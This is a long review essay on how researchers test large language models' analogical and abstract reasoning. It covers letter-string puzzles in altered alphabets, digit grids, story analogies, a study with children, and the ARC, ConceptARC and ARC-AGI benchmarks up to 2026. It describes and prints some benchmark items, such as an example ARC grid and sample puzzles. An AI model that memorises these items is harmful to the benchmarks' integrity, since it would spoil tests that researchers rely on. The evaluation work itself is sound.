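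Lewis and Mitchell checked whether the models could read the new alphabets by asking which letter came before or after a given one. GPT-4 named the next letter correctly almost every time, even in the symbol alphabets, and the previous letter 97% of the time when the letters involved had moved. In alphabets with two letters moved, GPT-3.5 named the previous letter correctly in only 49% of the cases that involved a moved letter. Misreading the alphabet may therefore explain some of GPT-3.5's failures on the analogies, but it can't explain most of GPT-4's.

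The marking could also have been unfair to the models, since a literal answer such as *ijke* counted as wrong. In samples of wrong answers, Lewis and Mitchell found that 39% of people's followed another valid rule, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. Counting such answers as correct would raise people's score to about 85% and GPT-4's to about 57%, leaving a gap almost as large as before. This estimate is rough, because the samples did not reflect how often people and models got each kind of problem wrong. The GPT models also made mistakes that very few people made, such as using the ordinary alphabet or adding two letters instead of one.

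### Harder strings, grids and stories

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) added harder letter strings and two other kinds of problem from the original study. They report 263 participants for the letter strings. The results for simple strings seem to come from their earlier paper, because the models' scores and the number of human answers are the same, so they don't count as a replication.

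| Complications in the letter string | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 49% | 35% | 45% |
| One | 36% | 33% | 18% | 27% |
| Two | 32% | 19% | 13% | 22% |
| Three | 26% | 16% | 8% | 20% |

GPT-3 scored almost as high as people on strings with one complication, but its score excludes the symbol alphabets, which the others had to attempt. People's accuracy also fell substantially on the symbol alphabets, so their robustness had limits. With three complications, people and models alike did badly in every alphabet. The contrast between people's steady accuracy and the models' falling accuracy is clear only on easy puzzles, where people's scores were high to begin with.

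The digit puzzles are three-by-three grids with one number missing. If the rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5, and 4 5 and a gap, the answer is 6. In the original study the gap was always at the bottom right. Lewis and Mitchell moved it to a random position in one variant and replaced the digits with symbols in another. They tested 301 people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| | Original grids | Gap moved | Symbols for digits |
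|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 48% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

Both models did better than people on the original grids but much worse than people when the gap moved. GPT-4 correctly identified the gap's position in all nine trials, so it had not simply overlooked it. The models may do better with a gap at the end because they learned to continue text, but Lewis and Mitchell did not test this.

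Symbols made almost no difference to the models in the grid puzzles, although they had caused the steepest fall with letter strings. The symbol grids left out puzzles in which numbers count up or down, because symbols have no natural order. To solve the rest, a model mainly had to notice which symbols matched and which differed. Unfamiliar characters alone therefore don't explain the failures with letter strings. The models had more trouble using an unfamiliar *order*, which also fits GPT-3's success at removing repeated letters from Hodel and West's strings.

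In the story problems, the solver reads one story and picks the better analogy from two others. In one problem, a hungry mule thinks some pears look rotten and wants to find out if he is right, but can't reach them. In the correct answer, a girl thinks some records look bad and wants to buy them to check, but can't afford them. In the wrong answer, she wants the records, can't afford them, and only then decides that they are probably boring. The people and objects are the same in both answers, but the order of cause and effect differs.

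GPT-4 chose correctly in all 18 problems when the right story came first, but in only 13 when it came second. The 245 human participants scored 78% either way. Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that the right story often matched the original sentence by sentence, so they rewrote it to remove this clue. GPT-4's score fell from 86% to 72%, and people's from 78% to 70%. They acknowledge that GPT-4's larger fall could be chance, because there were only 18 stories. With the rewritten stories, GPT-4 still did about as well as people.

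The results vary too much to support a single statement about how the models reason. In the University of Amsterdam's *Why GPT can't think like humans* (2025), Lewis and Mitchell say that GPT models "often rely on superficial patterns rather than deep comprehension". They are more cautious in their paper, where they note that they did not examine how people or models arrive at their answers. They also narrowed the paper's title for publication to *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models* (2025), which is a better title because they tested only OpenAI models.

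### Is it a failure to count?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, defended their original claim. They pointed out that they had invented the digit grids themselves, so GPT-3 could not have memorised them. They also thought that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because the solver has to convert each letter into its position in the new list. Language models are bad at such counting, they argued, so a model might identify the analogy and still get the answer wrong.

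To test this, they gave Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. In one problem, *qahv* changes to *qahm*, and the model has to change *kwbf* in the same way. GPT-4 hadn't been told to use code or that positions mattered, but it wrote a few lines of code to look up each letter's position. It found that the last letter had moved from position 15 to 17, so it moved *f* forward two places and correctly answered *kwbt*.

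With code, GPT-4's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the 196 people given the same kinds of problem. Without code, it did much worse. Webb and colleagues' error counts imply that GPT-4 with code got 70 of 120 problems right, or 58%. On problems with a step of one place, it solved 28 of the 30 that involved extending a sequence or finding a successor or predecessor. It solved none of the 20 that involved fixing a sequence, though 16 of its answers followed another valid rule. It did about equally well with a freshly shuffled alphabet, so memorisation is unlikely to explain its successes.

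Lewis and Mitchell rejected the claim that the puzzles require counting. Suppose *bfzt* changes to *bfzn* in the shuffled alphabet and the solver has to change *pdic*. GPT-4 with code would turn the letters into numbers and add one to the last number. But a person can look along the printed alphabet, see that *s* comes after *c*, and answer *pdis* without knowing that *c* is the 24th letter. In their work on Copycat, Hofstadter and Mitchell had avoided puzzles that depended on arithmetic facts, such as *t* being eleven letters after *i*.

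Lewis and Mitchell have the better argument about their own puzzles. GPT-4 could nearly always name the next letter in their altered alphabets, and most of the simple puzzles require little more than that once the solver has seen the rule. Webb and colleagues' reply works better against Hodel and West, whose puzzles require a step of two places. When GPT-4 had to extend a sequence by such a step, it got nine out of ten wrong even with code available, because it treated the step as one place and did not use the code to check.

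Webb and colleagues also changed GPT-4's instructions when they let it run code to count. They told GPT-4 without code to give only the answer, but GPT-4 with code had no such instruction and usually wrote out its reasoning at length. Its improvement could have come from counting accurately, from working step by step, or from both. They could have separated these by letting GPT-4 write out its reasoning without running code, but they report no such test.

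Webb and colleagues are right that an extra demand can hide an ability. Mitchell makes the same point in her principle about performance and competence, and both cite a study by Hu and Frank in support. They disagree over whether working with a new alphabet is an extra demand or part of the analogy. If making an analogy only means recognising that two changes follow the same rule, then finding the next letter is a separate task. But Lewis and Mitchell wanted to know whether a model could apply an idea such as "successor" where the usual order no longer holds. For that purpose, finding the next letter is part of the test, and a model that needs code to do it has shown a useful but less flexible ability. Webb and colleagues themselves say that using code is not a humanlike solution.

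### Children and secret codes

Hodel and West had pointed out a flaw in judging models by whether they beat people. Adults would probably beat children on these puzzles too, but nobody would conclude from that that children can't reason by analogy. Claire Stevenson, of the University of Amsterdam, worked with Alexandra Pafford, Han van der Maas and Mitchell to test children, in a study published in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in 2026.

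Stevenson and colleagues compared 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models from 2024. Everyone attempted five short puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, then the same kinds of puzzle with Greek letters and with a made-up list of keyboard symbols. The researchers told the children that the strange characters were "secret code" letters. They gave the models the Greek letters by name. They also included the earlier questions and answers with each new question so that the models could learn as they went.

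| Share correct | Ordinary alphabet | Greek letters | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o easily outscored the children in the ordinary alphabet but scored lower than they did with symbols. The children scored lower than the adults in every alphabet, but neither group did worse in the unfamiliar ones. A model's high score in the ordinary alphabet was therefore a poor guide to its performance in others. Llama, for example, outscored the children with Greek letters, but its score with symbols was less than half theirs.

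Stevenson and colleagues then asked the models to name the letters before and after a given one, which bears on the argument about counting. Llama had trouble with this in the symbol list, which may explain much of its low score there. But Claude did about equally well in all three alphabets, though its analogy score fell from 68% to 46%. In another test, all four models could repeat letters or symbols in any alphabet, but had trouble using their order to find the symbol before a given one or two places after it.

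The models also gave literal answers that fit the example but that the people never gave, such as changing *gh* to *gc* because *ab* had changed to *ac*. These made up 13% of GPT-4o's answers and 21% of Gemma's. Counting them as correct would raise GPT-4o's average over the three alphabets from 65% to 78%, compared with the children's 66%. The models' ranking against children therefore depends partly on whether literal answers count as correct.

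Stevenson and colleagues conclude, in agreement with an earlier claim, that robust transfer of analogies is uniquely human, but their evidence is too narrow to support this. They tested four models on five short puzzles per alphabet and limited each answer to ten tokens, or word-pieces, which is too few to work through a problem.

### Models that write out their steps

Neither Lewis and Mitchell nor Stevenson and colleagues tested reasoning models. Lewis and Mitchell left them for later work and, like Webb and his colleagues, argued that a simple request without worked examples is the most appropriate test of a model's ability to reason by analogy. But they also suggested that people may have coped with the altered alphabets because they can reflect on their own thinking. People had 20 to 30 minutes for 14 puzzles and could check an answer before giving it. A model that must answer at once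 has no comparable chance to notice that it has used the wrong alphabet.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) examined two smaller models, a Gemma model and Alibaba's Qwen 3-4B, using three-letter puzzles in the ordinary alphabet. To find which parts of the network carry the rule, the researchers swapped internal activity between prompts that had the same letters but different rules. After two worked examples, both models solved most puzzles that required the next letter. Puzzles that required the previous letter were harder. On these, Gemma got the changed letter right only 24% of the time, although it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly. The models in Stevenson's study also had difficulty going backwards, so this weakness doesn't depend on an unfamiliar alphabet. It may reflect training on text that nearly always runs forwards.

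Larger reasoning models will probably do much better on the altered alphabets. They write out their steps, as GPT-4 did when it could use code, and a model that can solve the unit distance problem should be able to find the letter after *b* in a list of 26 letters. But a high score on Lewis and Mitchell's puzzles would be hard to interpret, because the puzzles have been public since 2024 and may be in the training data. A new test would need new alphabets, and its puzzles would have to be hard enough to challenge the models but easy enough for people to solve reliably.

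## ARC and ConceptARC puzzles, from GPT-4 to o3 and after

The computer scientist François Chollet had tried to make such a test in 2019. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of 1,000 puzzles in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another. Chollet made every puzzle by hand, published 800 and kept 200 secret so that nobody could train a program on the puzzles used to score it. He also left out words and other learned symbols, which should make a language model's memory of text much less useful.

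### How an ARC puzzle works

A puzzle usually begins with two to four demonstrations, each showing a grid before and after the same unstated rule is applied. The solver then gets a new grid and has to produce the changed version cell by cell, with no list of answers to choose from.

People see the grids in colour, but researchers usually give a language model a matrix of digits, in which 0 stands for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red, 3 for green and so on. Here is a demonstration from an easy puzzle that Mitchell's group used as a worked example for GPT-4. The grid has six rows, and the three left out here contain only 0s:

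```
Row 2:   0 3 0 0 0 0   becomes   0 0 3 0 0 0
Row 3:   0 3 3 3 0 0   becomes   0 0 3 3 3 0
Row 4:   0 0 0 3 0 0   becomes   0 0 0 0 3 0
```

The green shape has moved one cell to the right. But the pair also fits a rule that moves the shape right until only one empty column remains beyond it, so a solver needs other demonstrations to exclude such alternatives. In the puzzle's last grid the shape is pink and has a different outline, so the solver has to see that the rule concerns only position.

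Solving even this puzzle requires some prior knowledge. The psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler proposed that people are born with, or very soon acquire, "core knowledge" of objects, small numbers, simple geometry, and agents that pursue goals. Chollet designed his puzzles to require only the first three. In the example, the solver has to treat the five 3s as one object that stays the same when it moves. Other puzzles involve counting shapes, finding the largest one or noticing a symmetry.

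The digits contain the same information as the colours but make some of it harder to find. In a grid six cells wide, the cell directly below another comes six numbers later in the text, so a vertical line that a person sees at a glance becomes a series of digits six places apart.

ARC was hard for programs of every kind. The program that won a 2020 competition on Kaggle, a machine-learning contest website, solved 21% of 100 secret puzzles. Its programmer had written 142 operations by hand, such as rotating a grid or picking out the largest object, and the program searched for a sequence of them that turned every "before" grid into its "after" grid. The programmer did not think the solution brought anyone closer to AGI.

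### Why Mitchell's group made its own puzzles

Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, identified two weaknesses in Chollet's collection. Many of the puzzles are difficult even for people, so low scores could hide progress by machines. The puzzles also don't test each idea systematically, so a program that solves one puzzle about counting hasn't shown that it grasps counting in general.

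*Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (Odouard and Mitchell, 2022) had already demonstrated the second weakness. Odouard and Mitchell tested the program that came second in the Kaggle competition. It had solved a puzzle whose answer was the colour of the topmost stripe, and another in which objects moved to a red boundary. They wrote new puzzles based on the same two ideas, and the program solved 29% of those about top and bottom and only 8% of those about boundaries.

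ConceptARC extends this method to 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "count" and "same and different". The group wrote ten puzzles for each concept, and each puzzle has three grids to transform. Their later paper counts each grid as a task, which gives 30 tasks per concept and 480 in all. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver keeps only objects with the same shape, and in another, only lines that run in the same direction. In a third, a grey line divides the grid in two, and the solver copies both halves if they match but only the left half if they don't.

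Moskvichev and colleagues made the puzzles easy on purpose. They wrote that if a system did well across a range of puzzles about one concept, this would be "strong evidence that the system has understood the concept in a generalizable way". They admitted that a few puzzles had more than one reasonable answer, and that a solver could get a few others right by copying the grid. But they thought it highly unlikely that any program could solve most of a concept's puzzles with shortcuts.

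### People, GPT-4 and GPT-4V in 2023

The group recruited 482 people online and discarded the results of 67. Of these, 55 had given empty or nonsensical explanations of their answers, and 12 had failed at least two of the three easiest puzzles. The remaining 415 each spent about 45 minutes working on about 17 puzzles. They had three attempts at each grid, as did the programs.

GPT-4's prompt in the first paper contained little more than the grids. Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, thought this might not have explained the task well enough. In their new prompt, they explained that a single rule linked each pair of grids, listed ideas that might be relevant, such as counting, symmetry and containment, and included the solved example about the moving shape. If GPT-4 got a puzzle wrong, they told it so and asked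 for another answer.

| Share correct | People | Kaggle winner | GPT-4, first prompt | GPT-4, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top and bottom (2D) | 95% | 60% | 23% | 60% |
| Clean up | 97% | 50% | 20% | 43% |
| Count | 88% | 60% | 13% | 27% |
| Order | 83% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Extend to boundary | 93% | 77% | 7% | 20% |
| Extract objects | 86% | 43% | 3% | 13% |
| All 16 concepts | 91% | 52% | 19% | 33% |

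The GPT-4 figures in the table are for a "temperature" of zero, at which the model nearly always outputs the most probable next word. With a little more randomness, GPT-4 scored 25% with the first prompt and again 33% with the second. The first paper had therefore understated what GPT-4 could do, though not by enough to change the comparison with people. The prompt may not account for all of the improvement, because the second paper used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which OpenAI released after the first paper appeared.

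People and GPT-4 also made different mistakes. Many of the human errors were near misses, such as copying an object to the right place but deleting the original, and others were careless slips or signs of giving up. GPT-4's errors were harder to interpret. It would be a mistake to read too much into the total scores, though, because the Kaggle-winning program easily beat GPT-4 just by searching through operations that a person had written for this kind of puzzle.

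Mitchell and colleagues also tested GPT-4V, the version that could read images, because people had seen the puzzles as pictures and GPT-4 had seen them only as digits. To save money, they used only the 48 simplest puzzles, which had served as attention checks in the human study. People got 95% of these right, and GPT-4, reading digits, got 69%. GPT-4V solved 11 of the 48 (23%) with a worked example and 12 (25%) without one.

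The paper concluded that neither version of GPT-4 had robust, humanlike powers of abstraction. For GPT-4V this goes beyond the evidence, because a model that misreads the grids may fail whether or not it can find abstract rules. GPT-4V could not reliably turn a picture of a grid into digits, so the researchers had to ask it to describe its answers in words, and they counted an answer as wrong if it gave the right rule but misdescribed the grid. Xu, Li and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tested GPT-4V on 50 of Chollet's puzzles in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2023). It described two of the final grids correctly, and on three more it had the right logic but the wrong grid.

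### The 2024 prize entries and o3

In June 2024 Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize, a competition with a grand prize of $600,000 for the first program to solve 85% of a private set of puzzles. The program had to finish within 12 hours on the competition's computers, without internet access, and its code had to be public. The organisers renamed the benchmark ARC-AGI, although Chollet denied that solving it would amount to AGI. Nobody won the grand prize that year, but the best score rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024).

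On 20 December OpenAI announced much higher scores for o3, its unreleased reasoning model. Because o3 ran on OpenAI's servers, the organisers could not test it on the private puzzles without handing them over, so they used a "semi-private" set of 100 puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts, or samples, per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024. GPT-4o, OpenAI's best ordinary LLM, had scored 5%.

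Whether o3 matched human performance depends on which people and which puzzles are used for the comparison. Early estimates put the human average at about 85%, using parts of the easier training set. *H-ARC* (2024) found an average of 64% on the 400 puzzles of the public evaluation set. o3 beat that average on the same set, scoring 82.8% with six samples and 91.5% with 1,024. However, those puzzles had been online for years, and there is no matching human average for the semi-private set, which had not been.

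o3 generated 33.5 million tokens in 600 attempts at the semi-private puzzles, or about 56,000 tokens per attempt, roughly the length of a short novel. Making 1,024 attempts per puzzle instead of six took about 170 times as much computation and raised the score by 12 percentage points. OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so the cost was an estimate, which ARC Prize later revised to $26 per puzzle for six attempts and $4,560 for 1,024. The organisers had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

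### Chollet calls it a breakthrough

Chollet had long argued that scaling up LLMs would not solve his puzzles, and he quickly changed his assessment. He called o3's result "not merely incremental improvement, but a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that everyone would need to update their intuitions about AI. He added that spending more on GPT-4 could not have produced the same result.

In Chollet's explanation, an ordinary LLM stores millions of small programs absorbed from human writing, and a prompt retrieves one for the model to run. This works well on familiar tasks, but a new ARC puzzle needs a new combination of programs. He suggested that o3 searches possible chains of thought for one that describes the steps of a solution, probably using a second model to judge which chains look promising.

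He acknowledged that this was speculation, because OpenAI had disclosed very little. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thought that o3 might not search at all and could be a single language model writing out its steps. The score supports Chollet's claim that o3 could adapt to puzzles it had never seen, but it doesn't show how o3 did so.

Chollet did not think o3 was AGI. It still failed some puzzles that people find very easy. He expected it to score below 30% on the next version of the benchmark, and a smart person to score above 95%. He proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

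### Mitchell's three assumptions

The day after the announcement, Mitchell replied in her newsletter with *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* She called o3's performance "quite amazing" but explained that she valued ARC because of three assumptions, which she credited to Chollet's original paper. The first is that a solver should need little or no training on ARC puzzles, only core knowledge. The second is that one to four demonstrations should be enough to find each rule. The third is that a solver should use little computation, which she said Chollet mentions as something we "might" want.

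Mitchell thought the best prize entries of 2024 had broken all three. Their programmers made many altered copies of the public puzzles and trained an LLM on them. For each new puzzle, the program also made altered copies of the demonstrations and trained the LLM further on those. Some programs also generated many possible answers and chose among them by voting or other means. Mitchell was surprised that this worked so well and "a bit disappointed".

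Her case against o3 is weaker on the first two assumptions. OpenAI had trained it on 300 of the 400 public training puzzles, but Chollet published these for developers to use, and Mitchell notes that the organisers encourage them to. She asked whether o3 would do as well without this training, but ARC Prize had not tested such a version. OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model from the one tested. On the second assumption, Mitchell thought that o3 probably did not train on altered demonstrations.

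Mitchell's remaining assumption was about computation, and o3 clearly broke it. She had written on Bluesky that solving the puzzles by "brute-force compute" defeated their purpose. She withdrew the phrase in her newsletter, because brute force means trying possibilities blindly and o3's underlying LLM generates its chains of thought intelligently. She preferred "heuristic search", in which a program uses an imperfect guide to decide what to try, but she did not withdraw her complaint about cost.

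She was right to retreat, and the way o3 chose its answers gives another reason. As Mitchell understood it, the system made its attempts independently and returned the most common answer. Suppose o3 reaches the right answer in 30% of its attempts and the most common wrong answer in 20%. With six attempts, the wrong answer will often win by luck, but with 1,024 the expected count is 307 to 205 and the right answer will almost always win. Extra attempts help here because o3 already reaches the right answer more often than any single wrong one. If the percentages were reversed, extra attempts would make the wrong answer more certain to win.

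For Mitchell, a more pressing question than cost was whether o3 had solved the puzzles with the kind of abstraction they were supposed to test. She described a neural network that learned to play the video game Breakout extremely well, then did far worse when researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels. It had apparently learned which actions to take for particular arrangements of pixels, without learning general concepts such as "paddle" or "ball". She had no evidence that o3 had the same weakness, but proposed checking by testing it on variations of puzzles it had solved and on the same concepts outside ARC.

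### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's group launched ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, in March 2025. The best entry in that year's competition solved 24% of the private puzzles. By late 2026 the leading companies' models scored close to the maximum on both versions and on a third. The first three columns of scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The last column comes from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, and covers the setup that ARC Prize uses to compare companies' models on equal terms.

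| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, company's own memory features | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, and has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score depends on how many actions the player uses, and 100% means finishing every level of every game in no more actions than a typical person playing for the first time.

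In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low scores partly to the test's software, and reported much better results when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history.

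Zeng and colleagues went further by writing software that made a model express each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. On the public games, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13% to 95% without changing the model. The low scores had therefore been a poor measure of what the model could do with help. Mitchell's distinction between performance and competence should prevent people from mistaking one for the other. But the software also supplied a method that the model hadn't used unprompted, so the 95% measures the model and the software together.

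GPT-6 Astra, released in September, needed less help. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores on the semi-private games of 62.7% in the standard setup, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features. With those features, one version finished 96% of levels in fewer actions than the human baseline, and used about half as many on average. The organisers tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Excluding people who gave up probably made the baseline harder to beat.

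ARC Prize had expected people and machines to still differ in how many actions they took, even after machines could finish the games, and admitted that it was wrong. Astra also kept notes in its own compact code, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. Someone who works out a game's rules from a few trials, writes them down briefly and then plays efficiently is doing much of what Mitchell means by abstraction. But the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which limits how far the result applies beyond them.

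The cost objection has weakened too. On 4 December 2026 ARC Prize announced that Yi-Chia Chen had won the ARC-AGI-2 competition with 91.25%, and Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% with programs that run offline. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard in twelve hours on four modest graphics processors. Several copies of a compressed open-source LLM write and test small programs that transform the grids, and another process reviews the results. The system still uses far more computation than a person needs, but it costs far less than thousands of dollars per puzzle.

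Mitchell's first assumption is now the hardest to check. The companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell how many grid puzzles and games their models were trained on. Training on similar games could explain part of the rise from below 1% to nearly 100% in six months, though the models still had to learn the rules of games they had not seen. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. Its next benchmark, planned for early 2027, will be about inventing new ideas. Most people would find that hard too, so it would no longer follow Chollet's old approach of using tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for machines.

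### Did Mitchell set her conditions in advance?

The old complaint that sceptics raise the bar is partly fair here, because Mitchell published her three assumptions together, as grounds for doubting a result, only after o3 had passed. But parts of them had appeared in 2023, when Moskvichev and colleagues wrote that the puzzles should require only core knowledge and that solvers had to infer each rule from a few examples.

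However, they had not treated training on ARC puzzles as cheating. They had asked the people in their study to describe in writing how they solved each puzzle. They planned to test these instructions and add the ones that worked to the training data for a new machine solver, to see whether it would do better. Since they intended to train their own program on such puzzles, they can't consistently hold the same kind of training against o3, although the prize entries used huge sets of altered puzzles, which went well beyond that plan.

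The condition about computation has the least support in Mitchell's earlier work. Neither of the 2023 papers makes it a requirement, even though the Kaggle programs tested in them relied on search. ARC Prize limited running time from June 2024, so the idea was not invented to deal with o3. But a limit on computation makes sense as a competition rule, or as part of a definition of intelligence as efficiency. It is a poor test of whether a solver has grasped a concept, since a method that uses a lot of computation can still use the right concept.

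Mitchell called for testing variations on a concept more than two years before o3. This condition matters most for her argument because in 2023 she and her colleagues defined success as high scores across ConceptARC's groups of related puzzles. Her group later gave those puzzles to o3 and other reasoning models, and also asked them to state the rule behind each answer.

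## Right answers from unintended rules

A written rule can show whether a solver found the idea behind a puzzle or reached the right grid in some other way. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Claas Beger, Ryan Yi and colleagues, including Mitchell, tested three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4) on ConceptARC's 480 tasks. Beger and Yi work with Mitchell at the Santa Fe Institute. A preliminary workshop paper, *Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities*, covers o3 alone. Mitchell described the full study in her newsletter on 6 October 2025, in *Do AI Reasoning Models Abstract and Reason Like Humans?*, and the team revised and retitled the paper a year later for NeurIPS 2026.

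### Asking for the rule

Each model received the puzzles as matrices of digits and had one attempt to give the final grid and state the rule in words. The researchers kept the prompt close to the one ARC Prize had used for o3. They varied how much the models reasoned and whether they could run Python code. With medium reasoning and no code, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right, Gemini 66.0% and Claude 60.2%. Claude would have scored 72.5% if the researchers had accepted correct grids in the wrong format, such as those with brackets around the rows. GPT-4o, an ordinary LLM, scored 14.6%.

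For the human comparison, Beger and colleagues used unpublished data from the 2023 ConceptARC study. People got 73% of the grids right on their first attempt, slightly fewer than o3. The group had published a figure of 91% in 2023, which counted grids that people solved within three attempts.

The team then compared each rule with the one the puzzle's designers intended. They called a rule "correct-intended" if it captured the designers' idea, "correct-unintended" if it fitted all the demonstrations but relied on something else, and "incorrect" if it didn't fit the demonstrations. One team member labelled each rule, a second reviewed the label, and the group discussed any disagreement.

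One of Claude's unintended rules came from a puzzle about top and bottom in three dimensions. To a person, the picture looks like a pile of overlapping shapes, and the intended rule depends on which shape is at the bottom. Claude's rule was instead to divide the number of cells of each colour by the area of the smallest rectangle enclosing them, then pick the colour with the lowest result.

This usually works, because a shape at the bottom has cells missing where others cover it. Suppose a 5-by-5 red square lies under a 3-by-3 blue square. Red shows 16 of the 25 cells in its rectangle, or 0.64, and blue shows 9 of 9, or 1, so the rule correctly picks red. But if the shape on top is a blue plus sign made of five cells, blue fills only 5 of the 9 cells in its rectangle, or 0.56, while red fills 20 of 25, or 0.8, so the rule wrongly picks blue. Claude's rule would have given the right answer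 on all the puzzle's own test grids, so more tests of the same kind would not have exposed it.

Other unintended rules used the digits that stand for colours. In one puzzle about above and below, o3's rule was to find the cells with the "largest" colour and spread that colour upwards. This rule fit both demonstrations because the odd colour out happened to have the higher number in each. Someone looking at coloured squares instead of digits could not have thought of it, because the colours themselves have no numerical order.

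On the same puzzle, one model can also get only the grid right while another gets only the rule right. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell gives an example that people overwhelmingly described in terms of horizontal and vertical, as did Claude. o3 stated a rule that did not fit the demonstrations but happened to produce the right grid. Gemini's rule used numerical properties of the colour codes and fitted the demonstrations, but Gemini's grid was wrong.

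The table covers only correct grids. The models worked from digits with medium reasoning and could run Python.

| Rule given with a correct grid | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 72.7% | 72.4% | 80.3% | 74.0% |
| Unintended | 20.9% | 19.7% | 9.5% | 3.2% |
| Incorrect | 6.3% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 4.1% |
| Not classified | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. Without Python, o3 scored 77.1%, and almost 32% of its correct grids came with such a rule.

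### The missing human rules

People gave the intended rule with 74% of their correct grids, hardly more often than o3. The gap between o3's 27% and people's 7% for unintended or incorrect rules exists because the team could not classify almost a fifth of the human rules, which were unclear or did not answer the question. If all of those were unintended or incorrect, the human figure would rise to about 26%, nearly the same as o3's and higher than Claude's. If they split in the same proportions as the classified rules, it would be about 9%.

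The lower figure is probably closer to the truth. For people to do as badly as Claude, three in five of their unclassified rules would have to be unintended or incorrect, compared with about one in eleven of those the team could classify. Some participants also wrote about which buttons they had pressed, so a useless explanation doesn't necessarily mean the writer missed the idea. But the data can't rule out that people who explain their rules carelessly are also more likely to get them wrong.

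A second gap is harder to fill, because the researchers had no rules from people for the grids they got wrong. People got 73% of grids right and gave the intended rule for 74% of those, so they gave it in at least 54% of all attempts. The true share could be far higher, since someone may see the rule and then click on the wrong cell. Based on the paper's percentages, o3 gave the intended rule in 57% of all tasks. The study therefore shows that people who got a grid right were less likely than o3 to give a wrong or unintended rule, but not how much more often people find the intended rule overall.

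People also saw coloured pictures, while the models in this comparison saw digits. Beger and colleagues concede that people might take the same shortcuts if given digits, which nobody has tested. They reply that o3 also worked from digits when it earned its famous ARC scores, which other researchers had treated as evidence of humanlike abstraction. This is a good answer to those researchers, but it doesn't establish that people would find better rules than o3 from the same input.

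The team's count of words in the rules has the same weakness. People more often used words for objects, such as "shape" and "line", while the models more often used words such as "cell", "row" and "value". Anyone describing a matrix of digits would probably mention rows and values. The researchers also chose the two word lists after reading the rules, and they call the analysis preliminary.

### Digits and pictures

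Beger and colleagues treat accuracy as a measure of performance and the share of intended rules as a rough measure of competence. When they gave the models the puzzles as pictures, o3's accuracy fell to 5.6% without Python and 29.2% with it. Python probably helped by letting o3 use image-processing software.

| Share of all tasks, with Python | Right grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3, digits | 75.6% | 57% |
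| Gemini 2.5 Pro, digits | 60.4% | 46% |
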